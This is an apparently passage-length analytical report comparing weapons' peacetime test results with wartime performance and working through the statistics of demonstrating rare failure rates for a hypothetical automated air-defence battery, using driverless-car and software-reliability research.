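American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. The US Navy had no meaningful failure rate for it, because torpedoes were expensive and the Navy had not fired live ones at target ships. The magnetic exploder, designed to detonate the torpedo under a ship's hull, had undergone one live trial, in 1926, in which one of two torpedoes failed to explode.

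In combat, the Mark 14 torpedo turned out to have three faults that hid one another. It ran about 11 feet too deep, as submariners in Australia proved in 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net. Peacetime trials had used practice heads lighter than real warheads, along with unreliable depth instruments. Once crews corrected the depth, they found that the magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all. When they switched it off, they found that the contact exploder jammed on a square hit.

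In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese ship, and about 11 failed to explode. Engineers in Hawaii then dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates, and seven out of ten failed when they landed squarely. These figures cover only one attack and one fault, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole war. For much of the war the Navy's ordnance bureau had blamed the crews, who could not prove the torpedoes were at fault until they ran their own tests.

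The radar-guided Sparrow missile destroyed its target in roughly 70% of trials before the Vietnam War, but over Vietnam American crews fired about 600 and shot down fewer than 60 aircraft, a success rate of around 9%. Its designers had expected bombers flying high and straight, but North Vietnamese pilots flew small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. American rules also often required crews to see an aircraft before firing, which brought them too close for the missile to work well. Heat, damp and rough handling damaged the electronics, and many missiles malfunctioned before they could home in on a target.

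Crews caused some of the misses by firing outside the missile's limits. The test result was still a poor prediction of combat, since the same crews would be using the missile in the next battle. But the cause of the misses matters to anyone deciding whether to improve the missile or the training, and the US Navy eventually improved both.

Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself by satellite navigation. In Iraq in 2007, where nobody was jamming it effectively, the US Army reported that more than 90% of shells landed within four metres of the target. Daniel Patt, an analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% hit their targets when Ukraine first used the shell, but only 6% did six weeks later, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Neither of Patt's percentages came with a public count of the shells fired, so the exact size of the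 fall is uncertain. But journalists obtained Ukrainian assessments that also put the later rate below 10%, and Ukraine largely stopped using the shell.

Excalibur differs from the other cases because its first results in Ukraine were reasonably good. An assessor using wartime data from those first weeks would still have badly misjudged its performance in the following months. The Mark 14, by contrast, had its faults from the first day of the war and became dependable once the Navy corrected them.

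### Friendly fire since 2024

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 belonging to the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, and fired at a second jet, which narrowly escaped. Both aviators in the first jet survived. The Gettysburg has the Aegis combat system, as the Vincennes did in 1988, and both times the crew decided to fire. Navy investigators blamed too little joint training, weak internal checks and poor cohesion among the ships, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). These are mainly human and organisational failures, though they affected how well the crew could use the information on their screens.

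The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has produced several more cases. On 2 March three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". That phrase suggests a missile battery, and a researcher compiling errors by automated air defences might easily have included the incident.

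Later reports suggested that a human pilot had shot down the three F-15Es. According to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets*, officials familiar with the first findings believed that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles, one at each aircraft. Both types of aircraft carry identification equipment, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that nobody had explained why it didn't prevent the attack. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that three Iranian pilots later said on state television that they had flown into Kuwait at the time and caused the confusion. The pilots have an obvious interest in saying so, but if their account is true, an adversary contributed to the error without interfering with Kuwaiti or American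 electronics.

An American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to a preliminary military assessment (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot ejected safely. Investigators have not yet said whether the crew, their equipment or their orders were mainly at fault. The Pentagon has since announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), so anyone counting such incidents from now on will have to search for both terms.

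The one known incident of this war that may involve a fault in a Patriot battery is hard to classify. On 9 March an explosion damaged homes in Bahrain and injured 32 people. The American command blamed an Iranian drone. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood when the explosion happened, and noted that there was no drone debris. Bahrain's government then said that a Patriot had intercepted a drone over the area (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident*). The incident could be counted as a success if Bahrain is right, even though the debris or the blast harmed civilians, or as a failure if there was no drone and the interceptor exploded above people's homes without a target.

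The public can't calculate an error rate from these cases because it doesn't know how many friendly aircraft the Gettysburg tracked correctly during its deployment, or how many the batteries and fighters around the Gulf have identified since February. The incidents are evidence that such errors still happen and that people cause many of them, but they don't show whether the error rate has fallen since 2003.

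### Weapons that did as well as expected, or better

Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 was much better than in 1991 and gives no sign that its tests had been too optimistic. PAC-3 interceptors stopped only two of the nine Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, so improved versions of the older interceptor were responsible for most of the successes. The targets were easier in some ways, because they were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and didn't break up. The Defense Science Board thought the task was somewhat demanding, though, because the missiles had a short range and the coalition wanted to intercept them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons. Nine successes are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. A system that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 7.5% chance of stopping nine missiles in a row.

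Patriot arguably performed better in Ukraine than anyone could reasonably have predicted. In May 2023 a Ukrainian Patriot crew shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Russia had called impossible to intercept, and the Pentagon confirmed the interception. No earlier public test had included a Kinzhal. Wartime conditions can also be easier than test conditions. In the Falklands War of 1982, most of the roughly two dozen Sidewinder missiles that British Sea Harriers fired hit their targets, partly because the Argentine pilots were at the edge of their range and had little fuel to spare for turning.

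American equipment generally did very well in 1991, as GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Products* concluded, with Patriot as the notable exception. Early claims about other weapons were still too generous. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reported on internal Pentagon studies that lowered the F-117 stealth aircraft's hit rate from 90% to 60% and the Tomahawk cruise missile's from 85% to about half of the 288 fired. The studies corrected figures that officials announced during or after the war, so the corrections show how optimistic wartime reporting was, not how accurate peacetime tests had been.

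### Cases that never enter the record

The cases in this section overrepresent failures, which makes weapons look worse than they are. Historians write about the Mark 14 torpedo because it failed, and torpedoes that worked attract less interest. An inquiry usually follows when a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, but nobody records the times a battery correctly ignores one. Armed forces also keep many successes secret, because enemies could learn from a detailed account what the weapon can do. The full version of the Defense Science Board's report on Patriot, which presumably explains the nine successful engagements as well as the mistakes, remains classified.

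Some pressures make wartime results look better than they were. The Army office responsible for Patriot assessed its 1991 performance with help from Raytheon, the manufacturer. Sullivan and colleagues consider this a mistake, because both organisations had too much at stake to judge the evidence impartially. Misses are also easier to overlook than hits when missiles fall in the desert or the sea. Without the television footage, the Army's 59% success rate might have remained the accepted figure.

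Test results also tend to overstate the reliability of the weapons that reach combat, because governments tend to buy weapons that did well in trials and to cancel or redesign those that did badly. Some of the weapons they buy did well partly by luck. If two equally reliable missiles each undergo ten trials, and the government buys the one that scored nine instead of the one that scored six, that missile will probably do worse in its next ten trials, even under the same conditions. Part of the drop in performance between tests and combat therefore comes from this selection rather than from wartime conditions.

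A better study would include every new weapon an armed force took into a particular war, and record each one's test results before looking at how it performed there. It would have to cover the unremarkable successes and the weapons that crews hardly used. Most of the test reports are classified, so only governments could do the study, and they would have to let someone other than the weapons' owners score the results.

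### From the record to an estimate

The table sets out the comparisons for which some numbers are public. For two of them there was no usable prediction.

| Weapon and task | Peacetime or early figure | Later result in war | Cases behind the result | Main causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot against Scuds, 1991 | All engineering tests successful | 59% success by the Army's count; strong evidence for 9% | About 44 engagements | Faster missiles that broke up in flight |
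| Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003 | None published | 2 shot down | 41,000 flights | Faulty identification, broad criteria, isolated crews |
| Mark 14 torpedo, 1943 | Almost no live firings | About 11 duds in one attack | 15 torpedoes | Unrealistic trials, fragile exploder |
| Sparrow over Vietnam | About 70% success | About 9% success | About 600 missiles | Agile targets, rules of engagement, poor reliability |
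| Excalibur in Ukraine | About 70% hits in the first weeks | About 6% hits | Not published | Russian jamming |

Weapons usually do worse than their earlier results suggested, and sometimes far worse, when they face unfamiliar targets, are used in new ways or meet an enemy who has adapted to them. Selection bias exaggerates this pattern but probably doesn't create it, because investigators can trace many of the failures to specific causes. Weapons also tend to improve once their owners find the faults, unless the enemy adapts faster.

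The size of the gap is much less certain. For Sparrow and Excalibur, the success rate fell to between an eighth and a twelfth of its earlier value. The change looks smaller when measured by failure rate, since Sparrow's rose threefold, from about 30% to 91%. Patriot's predicted failure rate against the Scuds was zero, so multiplying it by any number would still give zero. Even perfect data on these weapons would therefore not give a researcher a single number by which to multiply the next test result.

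A multiplier would be even less useful for the invented battery. Most of these figures describe how often a weapon missed its intended target, which is common enough to count. The battery's *q* concerns a much rarer error, firing on the wrong aircraft. The public record of that error includes only one campaign with a known number of flights, in which two aircraft were shot down, and there is no published prediction to compare with that result. An assessor can reasonably treat the battery's bound of 1 in 1,000 as optimistic for a war, but this history provides no basis for replacing it with 1 in 300 or 1 in 30.

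## How many tests would show that a catastrophic failure is rare?

If the mix of aircraft on the test range is the same as in the war, a short calculation gives the number of tests an assessor needs. The next section drops this assumption.

### The 3/*N* rule

If the battery's failure rate is *q*, it handles one friendly or civil track correctly with probability 1 − *q*. If the tests are independent, it handles *N* of them correctly with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. A battery with a high *q* would probably make a mistake somewhere in a long series, so a clean record is evidence against high values of *q*. The assessor chooses a small probability α, usually 5%, and finds the failure rate that would leave only that much chance of a clean record:

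(1 − *q*)^*N* = α

Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so the solution is the upper confidence bound at confidence 1 − α. When *q* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *q* is very close to −*q*, and the equation simplifies to *q* ≈ ln(1/α)/*N*. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so the 95% bound is about 3/*N*. After 3,000 clean tests, the battery's bound is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. (At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Bishop and colleagues needed 4,602 tests for the same bound.)

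"95% confidence" means that a battery with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the battery is better than 1 in 1,000. If an armed force tested a hundred designs that all had a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about five would pass. The share of passing designs that are bad depends on how many bad designs manufacturers submit, which the test results don't measure.

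A bound of 1 in 1,000 is not very reassuring for a fleet. Together, the 40 batteries introduced earlier classify 1,000 friendly or civil tracks in a week of crisis, or 5,000 in five weeks. If *q* equaled the bound, they would fire wrongly five times on average over those five weeks. Assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong shot would be 99.3%.

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show how to predict a system's chance of survival instead of bounding its failure rate. For an observer with no prior opinion about the system, the chance that it survives a further period *t* after a clean period *t*₀ is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A battery with 3,000 clean tests therefore has a 37.5% chance of getting through the next 5,000 demands, and a 62.5% chance of firing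 on the wrong aircraft at least once. The 99.3% is the chance at the highest failure rate that the tests have not ruled out, while the 62.5% is an average over all the failure rates the battery might have.

A government might want 95% confidence that the chance of any wrong shot in those five weeks is below 5%. That requires about 58 tests without a wrong shot for every demand the fleet will face, or 292,000 in all. A range that flew 100 test tracks a day would need eight years to finish.

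### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who certify aircraft computers have an even harder version of this problem. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the requirement is not absurd, since a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But an observer with no prior opinion would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

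Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long to show that failure is rare enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, yet recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

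Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple design needed for protection from the system's own faults. The battery also receives few demands, which reduces the testing it needs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet the aviation standard, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. At a tenth of a second per track, a computer could replay 292,000 recorded tracks through the battery's software in about eight hours.

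This makes a tight bound on errors in the classification software feasible, but the radar and the operators can't run faster than real time. Someone must also decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli warn often makes a test slower than real operation. An armed force would still be wise to run the replay, as long as nobody presents the result as the failure rate of the whole battery.

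### What driverless cars have shown

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only putting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

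The American company Waymo had almost covered the shorter distance by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. An insurance-industry study of about 50 million of these miles, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about once every five million miles, which is often enough for a large fleet to show a clear difference.

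Deaths are rarer, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. The 275-million-mile figure applies only to a record with no deaths. It also comes from a death rate for all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

No armed force can collect evidence like this about the battery. Waymo's cars do the same job now as they will next year, and the company has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. The battery is in automatic mode only when an attack seems likely, and even then the whole fleet receives just 1,000 relevant demands a week. In peacetime, its owners could disconnect the launchers, let the computer classify passing aircraft and record when it would have fired. They would soon record millions of correct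 decisions about airliners on their normal routes, but hardly any about damaged fighters with dead radios.

### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and the 3/*N* rule ignores what they know. In Bayesian inference, the assessor includes this knowledge by stating how probable each possible failure rate is before the tests (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results. But a complete prior needs a probability for every possible value of *q*, and nobody has grounds for so much detail. When the tests produce few or no failures, those invented details can determine the answer.

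Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few prior beliefs that an assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to driverless cars, and it works the same way for the battery. Suppose the battery's engineers aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% confident before testing that they achieved it. The armed force wants to claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's one belief, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

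That worst-case prior puts all the probability on two failure rates. The 90% goes on exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that still meets the goal, because a better battery would be even more likely to pass the tests. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 1,000, because a battery that narrowly misses the claimed rate is the hardest kind of bad battery to detect. A battery that failed half the time would make a mistake within the first few tests, but one that fails once in 1,000 demands could easily pass several hundred.

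Suppose the battery passes 830 tests without a failure. A battery with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would do this about 92% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 about 44% of the time. The clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the better battery by about 2.1, from 9:1 to 19:1, which is 95% confidence. The 3/*N* rule would have required 3,000 tests.

In general, let θ be the prior confidence in the goal, ε the goal and *p* the rate that the assessor wants to claim. After *n* clean tests, the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the assessor's belief is

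θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Zhao and colleagues set the goal for driverless cars at one hundredth of the human death rate. If we are 90% confident before testing that a car meets this goal, the distance needed to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. If we are 10% confident, the distance rises to 476 million miles, because the odds start at 1 to 9 and driving without a death must multiply them by 171 to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

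The table applies the formula to the battery, with the same goal of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence in each claim.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests under the 3/*N* rule | With 90% prior confidence in the goal | With 10% prior confidence in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 | 520 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 830 | 5,700 |
| Below 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 | 67,000 | 460,000 |
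| Below 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last claim is stricter than the engineers' goal, and no clean record can support it. The assessor believes only that the rate is probably 1 in 10,000 or lower. A prior that puts 90% on exactly 1 in 10,000 and the rest on something worse fits that belief, but it gives zero probability to rates below 1 in 20,000. Evidence multiplies prior probabilities, so that probability stays zero however many tests the system passes. To make the stricter claim, the assessor would need separate grounds for believing in a lower rate. Testing can support the claim of 1 in 9,000, but it would take many tests because a battery at that rate is hard to distinguish from one at 1 in 10,000.

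An assessor with strong prior confidence can therefore replace more than two thousand tests with a judgement, but someone has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as safe as intended. They also expect more confidence in cars with a simple backup, such as a separate mechanism that stops the car, because engineers can check the backup by conventional methods.

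Such a track record is hard to build. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier uses, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next use to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A 90% probability therefore requires eight earlier systems that all met their goals. Few armed forces have eight comparable air-defence systems, and by the 3/*N* rule, confirming that just one of them met a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 demands would take 30,000 demands without a failure. Many weapons did worse in war than in trials, so 10% confidence that a new battery meets its goal may be easier to defend than 90%. At 10%, the conservative method requires more tests than the 3/*N* rule.

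### After one failure

Suppose that in test 2,000 the battery fires on a drone standing in for a friendly fighter. Kalra and Paddock's formula for records with failures puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 4.7/*N* after one failure in *N* tests, and 6.3/*N* after two. The testers now need about 4,700 tests in total, instead of 3,000, to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights in 2003, which gives a bound of about 1 in 6,500 per flight if the flights were independent.

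These figures assume that the testers chose the number of tests in advance. If they planned 3,000 and extended the series to 4,700 only because a failure occurred, a battery with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a second chance to pass. Its probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%, and further if the testers allowed more extensions.

A failure increases the amount of testing needed much more under conservative Bayesian inference. In the worst-case prior, the probability assigned to the engineers' goal moves to the lowest failure rate the assessor considers physically possible. An almost perfect system would hardly ever fail, so a failure is stronger evidence against such a system than against one that only just meets the goal. For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in a million billion miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even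 if the software is perfect. By their formula, one death would raise the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

That result depends heavily on the lowest possible rate, which is very hard to know. If that rate were a thousand times higher, the requirement would fall to about 920 million miles. In both cases, one failure more than cancels the advantage of prior confidence. The 4.7/*N* bound, which ignores prior beliefs, would require about 435 million miles after one death, less than half of either figure.

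### Failures that go unnoticed

A clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. If testers notice half of the battery's errors, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Testers should notice nearly all errors on a test range, but they will miss more when the battery classifies ordinary traffic with its launchers disconnected. If the computer labels an unidentified aircraft hostile and the aircraft then flies out of range, nobody may ever find out whether the label was right.

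Road safety researchers have the same difficulty with human drivers. Waymo cites an official estimate that 60% of American crashes that cause only property damage, and 32% of those that injure someone, go unreported to police. It corrects the human injury rate for underreporting but not the serious injury rate, for which it has no estimate of underreporting.

### Tests that are not independent

The battery's 3,000 test tracks might come from 30 days of flying, at 100 tracks a day. On any one day the weather, the crew, the radar settings and most of the aircraft stay the same. If these conditions determine whether the battery fails, the other 99 tracks add almost no information to the first, and the testers have effectively run 30 tests. The 95% bound is then nearly 1 in 10.

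Software failures tend to cluster for several reasons. An error can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next error more likely, or the program's surroundings can grow steadily more demanding (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). Inputs also tend to change gradually, so a fighter that flies into the combination of height and speed that makes the battery's software fail may stay there for many radar sweeps, and the rest of its formation may follow.

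Clean tests are weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures occur in runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model the tests with two numbers, the failure rate and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. Runs are then ten times rarer than failures, so a series of tests can easily miss them all, and 3,000 clean tests support a bound of only about 1 in 100 on the failure rate. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the one before, so 3,000 clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

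Assessors rarely know λ, so Salako and Zhao let them state how much they doubt that the tests are independent, and again calculate the worst conclusion compatible with that doubt. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". After many successes, further ones can even lower an assessor's confidence. A long clean record might mean that the battery is very reliable, or that it is unreliable and its failures come in long, rare runs. As the record grows, even a very reliable battery becomes less likely to have avoided every isolated failure, while the chance that an unreliable battery has not yet started a long run of failures barely falls. A few scattered failures would be evidence against long runs, so in some cases an assessor should be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

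### A thousand copies of the same software

Testing many batteries at once provides more trials for faults that differ from one copy to another, such as a badly soldered connection. It also provides more trials of the software, to the extent that the copies receive different inputs. A thousand batteries that each track a different aircraft provide a thousand trials of how the software handles aircraft, but only one trial of anything they have in common, such as an outdated list of enemy missiles or a mistake in the program's calendar.

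Patriot's clock error is an example of a common-cause failure. If the US Army had run 1,000 Patriot batteries for eight hours each, it would have recorded 8,000 hours without losing a target, even though every battery would have lost its targets after running continuously for about 20 hours. Running one battery for a full day would have exposed the error.

Engineers sometimes try to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. The battery could have two classifiers and fire only if both labelled a track hostile. If each wrongly labelled one track in 1,000 as hostile and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one track in a million. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more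 often than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A damaged fighter with a dead radio would probably confuse both classifiers.

A second classifier is still likely to help, but testers can't assume that the pair's failure rate is one in a million, and confirming that rate would take three million tests of the pair without a failure. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. Testers who ran both programs for 100 years would probably never see them fail together.

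### New software

All these calculations apply to one version of the software, and engineers will want to change it as soon as a test reveals a fault. Most repairs probably make a system safer, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that running the new version for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make the same point about cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, since a redesign after a death could make the earlier data obsolete.

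Some researchers have tried to estimate a program's failure rate by measuring how quickly it improves as engineers remove faults, then extending the trend. This can work for modest targets, but the most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones tend to be rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command and control system that, by its 40th failure, had been tested for 22 times its average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

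A new software version is usually very similar to the old one, so starting again from zero after each update would waste good evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record an assessor can keep. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death and then receives new software. An assessor who is certain that the new version is at least as safe needs no further miles. One who is 99% confident needs another 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, more than twice the original requirement. The last figure is so large because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its goal, but is only 80% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old.

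Waymo avoids the problem in its published figures by combining the miles from all its software versions, which is reasonable for judging the service so far but less informative about the latest release. With the battery's figures, 830 clean tests on the old version would leave about 240 to run on the new one at 99% confidence, and about 2,200 at 80%. During a war, an air-defence manufacturer may have to release new software every few weeks as the enemy changes its jamming, and the crews could not run 2,200 tests before each update.

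## What changes when an enemy chooses the conditions?

The calculations in the last section assume that the system will meet the same mix of aircraft in war as on the test range. An enemy can change that mix, deliberately or not, and a test record with no failures then supports a much weaker claim.

### A different mix of aircraft

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) calculates how far the upper confidence bound on the probability of failure rises when real use differs from the tests. The paper was written with nuclear reactor shutdown computers in mind, because engineers may misjudge how often each kind of incident will happen in the plant.

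Suppose testers sort the battery's friendly and civil tracks into classes. In class *i* they run *n*ᵢ tests, the battery has an unknown failure rate *q*ᵢ, and the class makes up a share *p*ᵢ of real use. The overall failure rate in real use is then a weighted average:

*q* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …

After a clean record, the assessor can't rule out any set of class failure rates that would have had at least a 5% chance of producing it. The chance of *n*ᵢ clean tests in a class is about e^(−*n*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), so the condition simplifies to

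*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + … ≤ ln(20) ≈ 3

The left side is the average number of failures the tests would have produced. The record is therefore consistent with up to about three expected failures, but the assessor doesn't know which class they belong to. The overall rate is highest if they all belong to the class with the most real use per test. That class would have a failure rate of 3/*n*ᵢ and would add 3*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ to the overall rate. The bound is therefore 3/*N* multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's real share to its test share, which reduces to the familiar 3/*N* when the real and test shares match.

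Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate this with 3,000 tests without a failure, divided into five classes. The table uses their numbers, with labels invented to fit the battery. The last column gives the 95% bound for a period in which every friendly or civil track belongs to the class in that row.

| Class of track | Clean tests | Share of tests | Bound if real use is all this class |
|---|---|---|---|
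| Friendly transport aircraft | 234 | 7.8% | 0.013 |
| Undamaged friendly fighters | 540 | 18% | 0.006 |
| Damaged friendly fighters with dead radios | 6 | 0.2% | 0.39 |
| Friendly drones | 720 | 24% | 0.004 |
| Airliners on their normal route | 1,500 | 50% | 0.002 |

With the mix used in testing, the bound is 0.001. Suppose heavy fighting moves a tenth of real use from airliners to damaged fighters, raising the fighters' share from 0.2% to 10.2%. That is 51 times their share of the tests, so the approximate formula gives a bound of 0.051. The formula overstates the bound when a class has very few tests, and the exact bound is 0.040. For the fleet of 40 batteries, this raises the upper limit on the average number of wrong shots per crisis week from one to 40.

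In the hour after a raid on a nearby airfield, nearly all the friendly aircraft approaching the battery might be damaged. The upper bound on the failure rate for that hour would be close to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.39. The true rate may be far lower, but six tests without a failure are too few to show that. For an untested class, the bound is 1. If a tenth of real use belonged to such a class, the overall bound would be just over 0.1, and more tests of the other classes could not bring it below 0.1.

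Assessors can easily underestimate this effect. When a tenth of real use moves to the damaged fighters, an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, another reliability researcher, gives a bound of 0.0021, about a twentieth of the correct figure.

### What extra tests can achieve

Testers can keep the bound low by giving the least-tested class more tests than its expected share of use calls for. If they run 300 more tests of damaged fighters without a failure, which takes three days of flying at 100 tracks a day, the bound stays at 0.001 when a tenth of real use moves to that class. Transport aircraft would then be the least-tested class, with 234 tests, and the bound would rise to about 0.0023 if the tenth moved there instead. Adding 300 such tests to each of the five classes, which increases the original programme by 50%, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class the tenth moves to.

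An enemy might shift the mix by much more than a tenth. Even after 306 tests of damaged fighters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 100 for an hour in which only damaged fighters appeared. To keep the bound at 1 in 1,000 for every possible mix, the testers would need about 3,000 such tests in each class, for a total of 15,000 tests and 150 days of flying.

For a reactor, a little extra testing is often enough to cover rare incidents. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that if a plant has 50 rare kinds of incident, testing each at least five times would add no more than 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence that the computer fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. Five tests out of 4,600 are enough for a kind of incident that causes no more than about one demand in a thousand. A burst pipe doesn't become more likely because the computer handles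 it badly, but an enemy who discovers a situation the battery handles badly has every reason to recreate it.

Even 15,000 tests would protect the battery only against an enemy who chooses between the five classes. The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each class is fixed, so the tests of damaged fighters must include the same mix of heights, speeds and kinds of damage as the war. If the battery fails only on damaged fighters that approach at one particular height, an enemy who makes pilots fly at that height can raise the failure rate without changing the share of any class. The testers could divide the classes more finely, but each new class would need another 3,000 tests, so a thousand classes would need three million. Even then, nobody could be sure that the classes separated the dangerous cases from the safe ones.

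### From peacetime to war

An assessor may also have a general opinion about whether war will be harder on the battery than peacetime. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine such an opinion with a clean record, again using conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, a driverless car has a clean record in one city, and its owner wants to use it in another. The first city corresponds to peacetime for the battery, and the second to war.

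The assessor starts with two beliefs. As before, θ is the confidence that the system meets its engineers' goal ε in peacetime. The new number, φ, is the confidence that its failure rate in war is no worse than in peacetime. The worst case compatible with these beliefs divides the probability among three possibilities:

- The battery just meets its goal in both peacetime and war (probability θ + φ − 1).
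- The battery narrowly misses the claimed rate *p* in both (probability 1 − θ).
- The battery is almost perfect in peacetime but narrowly misses the claimed rate in war (probability 1 − φ).

Clean peacetime tests count against the second possibility but not against the third, because a battery that is almost perfect in peacetime will nearly always pass them. After *a* clean demands in peacetime and *b* in war, the lowest confidence in the claim is *G*/(*G* + *H* + *K*), where

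*G* = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(*a*+*b*)

*H* = (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^(*a*+*b*)

*K* = (1 − φ)(1 − *l*)^*a* (1 − *p*)^*b*

and *l* is the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers physically possible.

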